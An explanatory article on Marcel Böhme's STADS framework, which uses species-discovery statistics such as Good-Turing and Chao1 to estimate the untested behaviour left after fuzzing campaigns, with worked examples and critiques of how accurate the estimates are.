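# STADS: Marcel Böhme's framework for software testing as species discovery

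## Treating test inputs as specimens: the model and its assumptions

STADS (Software Testing as Species Discovery) is a statistical framework for estimating how much of a program's behaviour a round of automated testing has left undiscovered. Böhme (2018) built it from methods that ecologists developed for counting species. An ecologist who has trapped beetles for a month knows which species turned up and wants to know how many did not. A tester who has run a program on a hundred million generated inputs has much the same problem, and Böhme proposed that the same methods could work for both.

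### Fuzzing and the problem of the quiet week

Fuzzing is automated testing in which a tool, the fuzzer, generates large numbers of inputs and runs the program on each one. One continuous run of a fuzzer on one program is a campaign. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the fuzzer in Böhme's experiments, starts from a few sample files, called seeds, and alters them at random by flipping bits, inserting boundary values and adding or deleting blocks of data. When an altered file makes the program execute a new branch, or execute a previously seen branch far more or less often than before, AFL adds that file to its seeds and alters it in turn. This feedback makes AFL a greybox fuzzer, whereas a blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without regard to how the program ran on earlier ones.

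Testers need instruments to see what happened in each run. Code coverage tools such as gcov record which statements and branches an input executed. AFL's instrumentation gives each input an identifier for the path it took through the program, though paths that cross the same points a similar number of times share an identifier. Compilers can also insert checks called sanitizers, which crash the program when a particular kind of fault occurs. AddressSanitizer does this for memory errors such as buffer overflows; other sanitizers detect race conditions, memory leaks or undefined behaviour.

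Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Hamlet and Taylor argued in 1990 that no amount of testing without a failure justifies any degree of confidence that a program is free of bugs. Measuring coverage does not solve this problem. A tester whose fuzzer has reached 60 percent of the branches cannot tell whether the rest are hard to reach or unreachable, so getting to 70 percent might take another day or be impossible.

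People therefore rely on intuition to decide when to stop fuzzing. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes a meeting with a security company whose blackbox fuzzer is used in certifying medical devices. The certification scheme specified neither how much fuzzing was enough nor what remaining risk was acceptable, and the company's representatives said the decision was based mostly on experience. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which in 2017 generated some 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects, gave each project roughly the same amount of time. Some of those campaigns stopped making discoveries within hours, while others continued to make them for days.

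### The unseen-species problem

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Fisher alternately added and subtracted these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …) and estimated 75 new species. The calculation required no other information about the butterflies.

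Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a version of the same problem while breaking Enigma ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good published the resulting method in 1953. The method uses the share of specimens that are so far the only one of their species to estimate the chance that the next specimen will belong to a new species.

Böhme uses this kind of reasoning to answer an objection John Rushby raised in 1992. Rushby pointed out that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and predict how the rest will behave, because physical behaviour is continuous. Software is discontinuous, so a test gives information only about the sequence of states it went through. But a species estimate infers the total probability of the unseen classes, which doesn't require inferring what one input does from what a similar input did. A small program can still contain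 a branch that executes with such low probability that no sample of realistic size will give any sign of it. Böhme replies that typical programs are not like that. This is an empirical claim, so his case depends on how well the estimators perform on real programs.

### The mapping, term by term

The example in the right-hand column is a campaign on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use.

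| Ecology | Fuzzing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblage: all the individuals in a place | Input space: all the inputs the fuzzer can generate | Every file AFL can derive from its seeds |
| Individual | One test input | One altered file |
| Species | A class of inputs that share a program behaviour | All files that take the same path with the same outcome, crash or no crash |
| Taxonomist's identification | Dynamic analysis of each run | AFL's path tracking together with AddressSanitizer |
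| Survey | Campaign | A week of fuzzing |
| Relative abundance | Probability that the fuzzer generates an input of that species | The chance that the next file takes a given path |

The tester chooses what counts as a species. It can be a path, a branch, a statement, a crash location, or any other discrete property of a run. Suppose the fuzzer could discover S species in total, and each input has probability pᵢ of belonging to species i. After n inputs, the campaign has found S(n) species. Species coverage, G, is S(n) divided by S. The discovery probability, U, is the chance that the next input belongs to an undiscovered species, which is the sum of pᵢ over all undiscovered species.

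Species coverage and discovery probability can look very different for the same campaign. Suppose a campaign has found 90 of a program's 100 species, and each of the missing ten has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing per input. Species coverage is only 90 percent, but the discovery probability is one in 100 million, so the tester can expect to wait about 100 million inputs for a new species.

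Fuzzers can collect far more samples than field surveys. Böhme cites a rain-forest survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 arthropods, of 6,144 species, from less than half a hectare. A fuzzer takes a million samples in minutes. However, Böhme expects a few species in a program to account for nearly all the inputs, while a huge number of others hardly ever appear. Ecologists call such an assemblage megadiverse and find it the hardest kind to estimate.

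### One species per input, or several

An input takes exactly one path through the program. For species of this sort Böhme uses the multinomial model, in which each input is a draw from an urn with S colours and the probabilities p1 to pS add up to one. If Xi is the number of inputs that fell into species i, the probability of a particular set of counts is

P(X1 = x1, …, XS = xS) = n! / (x1! · … · xS!) × p1^x1 · … · pS^xS

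The urn model doesn't fit when one input can cover hundreds of branches. The Bernoulli product model instead treats each input as a sampling unit, like the square frame a botanist lays on the ground before listing every plant species inside it. Species i is present in an input with probability p_i, and these probabilities can now add up to more than one. Böhme credits Anne Chao, the statistician whose estimators he adopts, with suggesting this model.

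Suppose one input covers branches A and B, a second covers A and C, and a third covers A, B and D. If each branch is a species, A has appeared three times, B twice, and C and D once each, so the campaign has two singletons (species seen exactly once) and one doubleton (a species seen exactly twice). If each path is a species instead, the same inputs give three singletons and no doubletons, because each input takes a different path. An estimate of how many species remain undiscovered can therefore be interpreted only once the tester has defined what counts as a species.

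The product form also assumes that branches are independent. In real code they are not, because an input must take an outer branch to reach the one inside it. The expected numbers of singletons and doubletons do not depend on this assumption, but margins of error calculated from the model do.

### Why the rare species carry the information

Böhme's main hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species lies in the rare species already discovered. Ecologists work from the same premise, which simple arithmetic supports.

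In a campaign of one million inputs, a path with a one-in-a-thousand chance per input will turn up about a thousand times, and the chance of missing it is practically zero. Its count would be about the same whether the program had no other paths or another ten thousand undiscovered ones, so the count can't be used to estimate how many remain. If a path's chance is one in a million, the campaign misses it with probability 37 percent, sees it once with probability 37 percent and sees it twice with probability 18 percent. Luck determines whether such a path becomes a singleton or goes unseen. Many singletons therefore suggest that the campaign missed many similarly rare paths, while a campaign with no singletons has probably found all the paths in that range of rarity.

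The reasoning is weaker for much rarer species. A path with a one-in-100-million chance stays unseen in 99 such campaigns out of 100, and a hundred such paths would together contribute only one singleton on average. The counts hold plenty of information about species somewhat rarer than those already seen, but very little about species that are rarer by orders of magnitude. This is why the Chao1 estimator, which Böhme relies on to estimate the total number of species, is strictly a lower bound.

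The estimates also need only a few running tallies, so the work of calculating them does not grow with the size of the program.

### Conditions for the estimates to hold

The sampling probabilities may be as uneven as the tester likes, but they must not change substantially during the campaign. For example, a compiler fuzzer may favour programs with loops, because loops have exposed more bugs in the past, as long as it favours them to the same degree throughout. A fuzzer that imitates the inputs of ordinary users also meets this condition.

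Greybox fuzzers break this condition by design. When AFL adds a file to its seeds, inputs that resemble that file become more likely, and so do the species in its neighbourhood. The estimation error caused by this change in sampling probabilities is called adaptive bias. Böhme argues that the bias fades because discoveries slow down and AFL adds fewer seeds, until in the limit it cycles through the same seeds for days and amounts to a blackbox fuzzer. This argument is sound for the limit, but a tester who must decide after twelve hours is nowhere near it, and experiments are needed to measure the error at that point.

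Every estimate also holds only for what this fuzzer can generate from these seeds. A limit on file size excludes any behavior that only large files trigger. Most fuzzers don't vary the operating system, date or processor. Some formats begin with a "magic number", a fixed sequence of bytes without which the program rejects the file, and random changes may take a very long time to produce it. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that skips Madagascar, home to many species found nowhere else. Singletons from the other forests would not indicate that those species exist.

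A bug counts only if the dynamic analysis can detect it. AddressSanitizer crashes the program on a buffer overflow, but an input that gives a user more privileges than intended will pass as normal unless the tester has a check for it. Ecologists misidentify specimens too. In one study, taxonomic experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60 percent of the time.

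The model also requires that the same input always belong to the same species. Programs whose behaviour depends on thread timing violate this requirement, so for them Böhme treats the thread schedule as part of the input.

Systematic symbolic execution falls outside the model. Tools such as KLEE analyse the program's code and construct inputs that each take a different path. Once the tool has covered a path, the probability of covering it again drops to zero, whereas the model assumes constant sampling probabilities. Every species would remain a singleton, so the Good-Turing estimate would put the chance of a discovery at 100 percent until the tool ran out of paths.

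### How new was the idea?

Böhme wrote that he knew of no previous work in software testing and analysis that estimated the total number of species, "for any definition of species". That claim is too broad if a defect counts as a species, because researchers began estimating the total number of defects in software several decades earlier.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) trace the practice to 1972, when Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. Planted defects proved easier to find than natural ones. In 1973 Basin used two testers instead and treated the defects the first tester found as marked animals. If one tester finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are common to both, the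 estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two have found 25 different defects between them, so about five remain.

Nayak (1988), in *Estimating Population-Size by Recapture Sampling*, proposed "recapture debugging" to estimate how many faults a system originally contained. Gupta and Lee (1988), in *Estimating Residual Fault Hitting Rates by Recapture Sampling*, extended that design to estimate the rates at which the remaining faults would appear, a quantity close to the discovery probability. Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*, applied capture-recapture to inspections, in which several people read the same document to find defects. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) surveyed the work that followed in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

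Briand and colleagues also tested an estimator from Chao (1987), *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, that Böhme uses under the name Chao2 for inputs with several species. Six to eight professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, and Briand and colleagues compared each model's estimates with the known number. Most of the models underestimated it. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough to use, and Chao's estimator produced no estimate in 12.8 percent of cases, because it needs at least one defect that exactly two people have found.

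Statisticians had also worked on when to stop testing. In *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, Dalal and Mallows (1988) weighed the daily cost of testing, f, against the saving, c, from fixing a bug before release rather than after. If each bug surfaces at a constant rate μ, testing should end as soon as (f/c) × (e^(μt) − 1)/μ reaches the number of bugs found by day t. A later note under the same title applied the rule to simulated data with 1,250 bugs, where finding a bug before release saved a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The rule ended testing on day 82, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left. Stopping then was the right economic decision under those costs, but it didn't mean the software was safe. Yang and Chao (the same Anne Chao) compared this and other rules by simulation and added two of their own in *Reliability-estimation and stopping-rules for software testing,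 based on repeated appearances of bugs* (1995).

These methods rely on bugs already found, so they are of little use to a campaign that has found none. Böhme discusses earlier work on that case. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a failure on the next test at 1/(n + 2) after n clean ones, and Littlewood and Wright developed related ideas in *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software*, prompted by discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection system. Laplace's rule depends only on the number of clean tests, so it gives the same estimate for a program that showed all its behaviour in the first minute as for one that still shows new behaviour every hour.

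STADS can distinguish between those two programs, which is Böhme's main contribution. He counts paths or branches, rather than defects, as species. This gives him samples in the hundreds of millions, compared with an inspection's half a dozen readers, and lets him make estimates before the first bug appears. He cites Chao's 1987 paper but not Briand and colleagues' earlier test of its estimator on software defects.

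## Calculating what is left and deciding whether to stop

Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo for a week and used the campaign to show what a tester could have calculated while it ran. After 12 hours, AFL's status screen showed 4,944 paths and no crashes, and almost 18 minutes had passed since the last new path. By 24 hours, AFL had found only about 150 more paths, but it had found the latest one just 31 seconds earlier. A tester could use those two screens to argue for either stopping or continuing.

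Pythia, Böhme's extension of AFL, also counts singletons and doubletons. These counts, together with the numbers of inputs and paths, are enough to calculate every estimate in this table.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, n | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Paths found, S(n) | 4,944 | about 5,094 | 5,392 |
| Singletons, f1 | 447 | 95 | not given |
| Doubletons, f2 | 70 | 42 | not given |
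| Discovery probability, U | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million | not given |
| Estimated total paths | 6,371 | about 5,201 | 5,408 |
| Path coverage, G | 77.6% | 97.9% | 99.7% |

### The chance of a new path

The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of singletons by the number of inputs:

U = f1 / n

At 12 hours, U is 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. The inverse, 1/U, is the number of inputs the tester can expect to run to find a new path. Here it is 142,000 inputs, which AFL ran in 1 minute 36 seconds. At 24 hours, U is 95 / 124.8 million, so the expected wait is 1.3 million inputs, or about 15 minutes.

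Singletons give this answer because an input whose path no other input took would have been a discovery had it come last. There are f1 such inputs out of n. The *When To Stop Fuzzing* chapter of The Fuzzing Book, an interactive online textbook, tests the estimator on simulated Enigma keys. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1 percent chance that the next message has a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 percent had a new key.

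AFL's screen shows the time since the last discovery, but that is a single waiting time and therefore very noisy. Even if discoveries arrive at a steady average rate, one wait in 20 will be shorter than a twentieth of the average, and one in 20 will be about three times the average or longer. Böhme found that the estimate based on the latest wait could change by four orders of magnitude within seconds. An estimate based on the median of the last 11 waits still swung by one to three orders of magnitude and lagged behind the true rate.

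If new paths had been arriving at random about every 97 seconds, the gap of 17 minutes 44 seconds at 12 hours would have had a probability of about one in 60,000. Either the Good-Turing estimate was too high or discoveries were coming in bursts as AFL moved between seeds. Over the next 12 hours, AFL found a new path about every five minutes, a third of the rate the estimate implied.

The formula is easy to misapply. If a campaign has 1,000 singletons after 20,000 inputs, the chance that the next input hits any undiscovered path is 1,000 / 20,000, so the expected wait is 20 inputs. In *Good-Turing Fuzzing*, the security practitioner bshastry (2018) used the same numbers but concluded that the next new path would take 86 billion more inputs. bshastry divided U by the number of undiscovered paths, assumed to be 4.3 billion, which gives the average chance of hitting one particular undiscovered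 path.

### The total number of paths

The Chao1 estimator adds an estimate of the undiscovered species, f0, to the number already found:

S = S(n) + f1² / (2 × f2)

If there are no doubletons, f1 × (f1 − 1) / 2 replaces the last term. At 12 hours the original term is 447² / 140, or 1,427, so the estimated total is 6,371 paths and AFL has found 77.6 percent of them. At 24 hours the term has fallen to 107, and AFL has found 97.9 percent of the estimated total.

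The formula is exact on average when all the rare species are equally likely. If the campaign is expected to produce each of them λ times, f1 will be about λ × f0 and f2 about λ² × f0 / 2, so f1² / (2 × f2) is about f0. If some are much rarer than others, the true f0 is larger than the formula's estimate.

The Fuzzing Book shows the effect with a blackbox fuzzer, which has no adaptive bias. After 200,000 random inputs to Python's HTML parser, the fuzzer had found 61 execution traces, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was 65.5. After 400,000 inputs, the fuzzer had found 67.

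Other estimators give quite different answers from the same counts. The first-order jackknife, which Böhme also describes, assumes there are as many undiscovered species as singletons. At 12 hours it gives 4,944 + 447 = 5,391 paths, one fewer than AFL had found after a week. The close match was luck, because at 24 hours the same method gives about 5,189. The second-order jackknife, S(n) + 2 × f1 − f2, gives 5,768 at 12 hours.

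### Forecasting further progress

A tester deciding whether to pay for another day wants to know what it will bring. Böhme uses an extrapolation formula by Shen, Chao and Feng for the number of species after m more inputs:

S(n + m) = S(n) + f0 × [1 − (1 − f1 / (n × f0 + f1))^m]

The formula treats all undiscovered paths as equally likely. The fraction f1 / (n × f0 + f1) is then the chance that one input hits a particular undiscovered path, and the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the m inputs hits it.

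Böhme's article doesn't apply this formula to the 12-hour screen, but it gives the figures needed to do so. AFL ran another 61.2 million inputs by hour 24, which makes the bracketed term 0.26. The predicted number of new paths is therefore 0.26 × 1,427, or about 370, while AFL actually found about 150.

The forecast was probably too high because many of the 447 singletons at 12 hours were paths whose files AFL had barely started to alter, rather than paths that were hard to reach. When AFL alters a saved file, the result often takes the same path again. With fixed sampling probabilities, about 116 of those singletons should have turned up again by hour 24. Only 95 singletons were left by then, so at least 352 had turned up again. Chao1 is a lower bound only if the sampling probabilities stay fixed, so here it could overshoot.

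The tester can also ask how many more inputs it would take to reach a chosen coverage, G*:

m = (n × f1) / (2 × f2) × ln[f0 / ((1 − G*) × S)]

Böhme advises aiming no further than halfway between the current coverage and 100 percent. At 12 hours, the halfway point is 88.8 percent. The term in square brackets is 2, because the target leaves half of the undiscovered paths still to be found, and the formula gives about 141 million more inputs, or nearly 27 hours. By then AFL should have found 5,658 paths, but even after a week it had found only 5,392.

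A rule of thumb from ecology is to extrapolate to no more than twice the current sample size, which here would have allowed 63.6 million more inputs. Böhme presents his halfway rule as a variant of this rule, but on these figures it allows more than twice as many additional inputs.

He also used the extrapolation formula to forecast statement coverage in the same program, where the total number of statements is known. Eight of his 11 forecasts came within one percentage point of the actual figure. He made the worst forecast ten minutes into the campaign, when coverage was 70.5 percent. The formula gave 71.7 percent for minute 15, but AFL suddenly reached 83.3 percent.

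### Thresholds for stopping

Böhme calls a campaign incomplete if its estimated coverage is below 95 percent and nearly complete if it is 98 percent or more. Between those values, he says the decision depends on other factors. He gives no derivation for these cut-offs, so they are best treated as conventions.

At 12 hours the advice for libjpeg-turbo is clearly to continue. At 24 hours coverage is 97.9 percent, just inside the middle band, and Böhme's comment on the screen is "We should probably abort!" He supports this by noting that another six days raised coverage by only about two percentage points.

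That comparison understates how productive the extra days were, because the estimated total also grew. After a week AFL had found 5,392 paths, about 190 more than the total estimated at 24 hours. It found about 300 of them in the last six days, whereas the extrapolation formula, applied at 24 hours, would have forecast 107. Measured against the week's count, coverage at 24 hours was at most 94.5 percent, which puts the campaign in Böhme's "incomplete" band.

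Stopping after a day may still have been reasonable, because the next six days used almost seven times as many inputs as the first and exposed no crashes. But a tester who reported covering 98 percent of the paths would have been wrong, and adding a margin of error would not have helped much. The interval formula in Chao's 1987 paper gives roughly 5,160 to 5,280 total paths at 24 hours and 6,000 to 6,870 at 12 hours. Neither range contains the 5,392 paths AFL had found by the end of the week, or the 5,408 that Böhme then estimated as the total.

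The estimate was even more misleading earlier in the campaign. Just before the sixth hour, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then AFL made a burst of discoveries and the coverage estimate fell steeply. A tester who stops the first time the estimate crosses a threshold risks stopping just before such a burst. bshastry raised the same concern about the discovery probability, which can dip below a threshold and rise again, and also asked how to choose the threshold.

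One option is to base the decision to stop on what further fuzzing would yield. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping when a campaign covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. As a budget rule, this is easier to defend than stopping at a percentage of an uncertain total, but it doesn't show that the program is safe.

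A client could instead set a maximum discovery probability, such as Böhme's example of one in 100 million. From the 24-hour figures, his formulas estimate that reaching this threshold would take about 610 million more inputs, or nearly five more days. That is far beyond the range in which ecologists would trust an extrapolation.

### From new paths to undiscovered bugs

The libjpeg-turbo campaign found no crashes, so there are no bugs to count. Böhme's argument for using the discovery probability anyway rests on the idea that an undiscovered bug is an undiscovered species:

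1. Split every path into two species, one for inputs that expose a bug and one for inputs that don't.
2. The campaign has found no bug, so every bug-exposing species is still undiscovered.
3. The discovery probability is the total probability of all undiscovered species. It therefore includes every input that would expose a bug.
4. The chance that the next input exposes a bug, which is the residual risk, can't be larger than the discovery probability.

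None of the inputs so far exposed a bug, so splitting the paths doesn't change the number of singletons, and the tester can keep using f1 / n. This argument applies only to bugs that the fuzzer can reach and the dynamic analysis can detect.

The bound applies to the true discovery probability, which the tester doesn't know and has to estimate, and the estimate can be lower than the residual risk. Suppose every input to a program takes the same path, and one input in a million triggers a bug there. After a million inputs, there is a 37 percent chance that the bug has not appeared. In that case the campaign would have no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability would be zero even though the residual risk is one in a million.

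When one input can belong to several species, as with branches, Böhme's article divides the number of singletons by V, the total number of species occurrences over all inputs. If each input covers 100 branches, V is 100 times n, the number of inputs, and the result can be far below the chance that the next input covers a new branch. In that case it is not an upper bound on residual risk. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, divide by n instead, which estimates the coverage rate, the expected number of new branches per input. That rate can't be smaller than the discovery probability, but it can be much larger, so they also propose a tighter estimator.

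### How much the guarantee guarantees

Böhme says that the discovery probability provides a "statistical guarantee" that no detectable vulnerability exists if the campaign has found none. His proof only bounds the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. If a program contains a bug that one input in a trillion would trigger, the probability that the bug exists is 100 percent, but the residual risk from it is one in a trillion. A bound on residual risk therefore does not limit the probability that a bug exists. The Fuzzing Book defines residual risk correctly in its main text, but its closing summary describes it as the probability that an undiscovered bug exists.

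A low discovery probability per input can still yield many new paths over a long campaign. At 24 hours the discovery probability for libjpeg-turbo was below one in a million, but another day at the same speed would run about 125 million more inputs. If the discovery rate stayed constant, those inputs would find 95 new paths, the same as the number of singletons. The extrapolation formula, which allows for the rate to fall, gives about 63, any of which could contain a bug.

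The estimate describes risk in use only if the fuzzer's inputs have roughly the same distribution as the inputs the program will receive. That may be possible for ordinary users, but attackers don't choose inputs at random. Someone who reads the source code can construct a file that triggers a fault, however unlikely AFL is to produce it.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this kind of inference. It concludes that running a fuzzer for 300 hours without finding a vulnerability provides little or no evidence about how many remain. One reason it gives is that testers often can't tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. This is much less of a problem when counting paths, which the instrumentation identifies automatically. The paper also objects that the statistics assume program outputs are independent, which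 they aren't, and this objection does apply to STADS. A campaign that finds no vulnerabilities doesn't reveal how many remain, as the paper says, but it does put an upper bound on how often the same fuzzer is likely to hit one.

That limit can be calculated without counting paths. After n inputs that expose no bug, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will at 1 / (n + 2), or about 8 in a billion after 24 hours. The Good-Turing figure is 95 times higher. Böhme argues that his approach is more accurate because it uses information about the program's structure, but a simple calculation gives a tighter bound. If the chance of exposing a bug were more than 3 / n per input, n inputs would all miss with a probability below 5 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 3 / n, or 24 in a billion.

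Lee and Böhme describe the discovery probability as the best possible upper bound when nobody knows which species are bugs, in the sense that every undiscovered species might be one. The 3 / n bound also uses the fact that the bugs were already in the program when the campaign began and that every input missed them. Good-Turing is more useful for measuring how much behaviour the fuzzer has yet to exercise.

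The estimate f1 / n needs a margin of error. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1 / n and takes this as a sign that the estimate is accurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) narrows the worst-case error to between 0.608 / n and 0.618 / n. For 124.8 million inputs, the square root of that error is about 7 in 100,000, some 90 times the estimate, so the worst-case result is not useful for a probability this small.

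The ratio between the estimate and the true value is what matters at this scale. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that this ratio approaches one only under assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed, and that every estimator needs such assumptions.

A tester can calculate an interval from the campaign's own counts. The standard error is the square root of (f1 + 2 × f2), divided by n, and the usual large-sample interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. At 12 hours this gives 6.3 to 7.8 new paths per million inputs. Over the next 12 hours AFL averaged about 2.5, although by the extrapolation formula the rate should have fallen only to 5.2 by the end of that period. The interval was too narrow because it allows for chance variation but not for adaptive bias. Here the bias made the campaign look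 less complete than it was, but it can also make a campaign look more complete. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) reports experiments in which the STADS estimators substantially understated the residual risk of a greybox fuzzer.

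## How accurate the completeness estimates proved

Böhme tested the estimators on six programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, ranging from a JSON parser with 44,000 lines of code to the network analyser Wireshark, with 3.5 million. He ran Pythia, his version of AFL with the estimators added, ten times on each program for 100 hours, always with the same seeds. The table shows the average number of paths found, with the estimated path coverage in brackets.

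| Program | 6 hours | 48 hours | 100 hours | 6-hour paths as a share of 100-hour paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 (98.7%) | 2,657 (99.9%) | 2,665 (99.9%) | 98.0% |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 (95.2%) | 2,547 (99.4%) | 2,623 (99.6%) | 84.8% |
| openssl | 1,041 (86.3%) | 1,356 (93.3%) | 1,444 (88.6%) | 72.1% |
| libxml2 | 5,071 (57.3%) | 6,672 (67.3%) | 7,656 (66.0%) | 66.2% |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 (71.8%) | 2,554 (99.3%) | 2,568 (99.6%) | 94.2% |
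| wireshark | 427 (98.0%) | 454 (99.1%) | 456 (99.3%) | 93.6% |

(libjpeg-turbo has fewer paths here than in the week-long example because Böhme used a different test driver, the small program that passes each input to the library.)

The estimates were most useful for distinguishing programs whose campaigns were nearly complete from those with many paths left to find. By the six-hour estimate, json was almost complete, and the next 94 hours produced only 53 more paths. The estimate for libxml2 was still 66.0 percent after 100 hours, so Böhme let those campaigns run for 800 hours. The average count rose from 7,656 to 10,846 paths, which confirmed that many had remained undiscovered. The 100-hour figures imply a total of about 11,600 paths, which the longer campaigns did not exceed. The totals implied at six and 48 hours, about 8,850 and 9,900, were too low.

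The last column of the table is an upper bound on true coverage at six hours, because every path found later already existed then. For wireshark, the estimate was 98.0 percent, which is nearly complete by Böhme's thresholds, but true coverage was at most 93.6 percent, which is incomplete by the same thresholds. The estimates for libjpeg-turbo and openssl were too high by at least 10 and 14 percentage points respectively, while the estimate for ffmpeg was far too low.

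For openssl, estimated coverage fell from 93.3 to 88.6 percent between hours 48 and 100, even though Pythia found 88 more paths, because the estimated total grew faster than the path count, from about 1,450 to 1,630. Böhme explains that openssl has many rare paths with very unequal probabilities, so Chao1's lower bound keeps rising as the fuzzer reaches rarer ones. If a campaign's coverage estimate stays flat while its path count keeps rising, the estimated total is rising in proportion to the count and doesn't predict the final number of paths.

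Böhme also compared his coverage estimates with AFL's own optional stopping rule, and the estimates were a better guide to when to stop for both openssl and ffmpeg. AFL works through its saved files in cycles, and the rule stops it after the first cycle, from the hundredth onward, that finds no new path. The rule would have stopped the openssl run at six hours, but about 400 more paths appeared by hour 100. It would have kept the ffmpeg run going past 48 hours, after which only 14 more paths appeared.

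### False asymptotes

The number of discovered paths can level off long before the fuzzer has found most of the program's paths. Many file formats begin with an identifier, and the program rejects any file without it. A four-byte identifier has about 4.3 billion possible values, so random changes may take days to produce the right one. Until then, every singleton comes from code in front of the check. As those paths turn up again, the number of singletons falls and estimated coverage climbs towards 100 percent, because the counts contain no information about the code behind the check. When an input gets through, AFL saves and alters it, and many new paths appear at once.

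Path discovery can level off and then rise again, and Böhme calls the earlier plateau a "false" asymptote. His libjpeg-turbo campaigns had one during the first 18 hours. One of the ten campaigns stayed at about 2,000 paths until around hour 65, then jumped to about 2,500. A tester who stopped that campaign at hour 60 would have missed at least a fifth of the paths.

Böhme argues that adaptive bias fades as discoveries slow down. His experiments fit this argument, since the jumps became rarer and smaller over time and most came in the first few hours. But discoveries also slow down before a jump, so a tester watching one campaign can't conclude from a slowdown that the bias has gone.

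### What the 2018 errors were measured against

Nobody knows the true number of paths in the tested programs, so Böhme's formula substitutes "the estimated total number of paths" for the same run at 100 hours. By this measure, he reports, the estimated total came within 10 percent of the true number by hour 12 for four programs and by hour 48 for libxml2 and openssl. He acknowledges that the 100-hour figure may be far below the true number.

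This makes the test circular, because an estimate compared with its own final value must reach zero error at hour 100, whatever formula produced it. The shrinking error therefore can't show that the estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows, although Böhme interprets it as evidence of this property, called consistency. His results also can't show high precision at the end, because he measures precision as the spread of the errors across the ten runs. Every run's error is zero at hour 100, so the spread is too, even if the runs produced ten different totals.

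Early in the campaigns, the estimates changed too much to guide a decision to stop. After one minute, the estimate for json was about seven times its final value, while the estimate for ffmpeg was 90 percent too low. Over the next few hours, the ffmpeg estimate rose to more than six times its final value.

Böhme compared his forecasts with the number of paths the fuzzer went on to find. From hour 18 onwards, forecasts of up to four hours ahead were within 2 percent of the actual count. After hour 48, however, a forecast of no new paths would also have been within 2 percent, because even libxml2, whose path count was growing fastest, gained only about 1 percent every four hours. In the first 12 hours, when a forecast would have been more useful, forecasts ranged from 20 percent too low to 50 percent too high.

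### Looking for the true total

In *Reachable Coverage* (2023), Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues examined whether long fuzzing campaigns reach their maximum branch coverage. They used week-long campaigns from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, which ran 11 fuzzers on 32 programs and took more than a century of processor time. For 31 of the 32 programs, they found no sign that coverage had reached a limit.

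Liyanage and colleagues plotted coverage on a logarithmic time axis, and many of the curves were straight lines. On such a line, a campaign that found 500 new branches between hours 1 and 10 would find about 500 more between hours 10 and 100. On an ordinary time axis the same curve seems to flatten out, so the campaign looks nearly finished. They therefore criticise the 2018 evaluation for assuming that its campaigns had finished, although they give the cut-off as 24 hours rather than 100. They add that a campaign might reach a limit if it started from seeds collected over many years of fuzzing.

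Five C programs of 173 to 570 lines each provided known totals for testing the estimators, because AFL++, a community-maintained successor to AFL, covered everything it could reach in each program within a million inputs. Coverage was measured in basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches inside them. All seven estimators started too low. In two programs the fuzzer got stuck at an obstacle, and the estimates stayed too low until it got past. Most of the estimators later overshot, by up to 15 percent on average, before settling on the correct total. The two jackknife estimators did best.

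The estimates were much less accurate for larger programs. Liyanage and colleagues ran 30 week-long campaigns on each of six programs. This table compares the average estimates after one day with what AFL++ had found by the end of the week.

| Program | Blocks found in one day | Range of the seven estimates | Blocks found in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
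| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |

By the end of the week, the actual count had passed 38 of the 42 estimates made after one day. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after the point on a mountain that climbers mistake for the summit. For gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven estimators put coverage at 100 percent after a day, but the fuzzer later found more. The first-order jackknife, one of the two best estimators on the small programs, gave the lowest estimate for ffmpeg, freetype2 and jasper. How well an estimator does on a 500-line program is therefore a poor guide to whether to use it on a large one.

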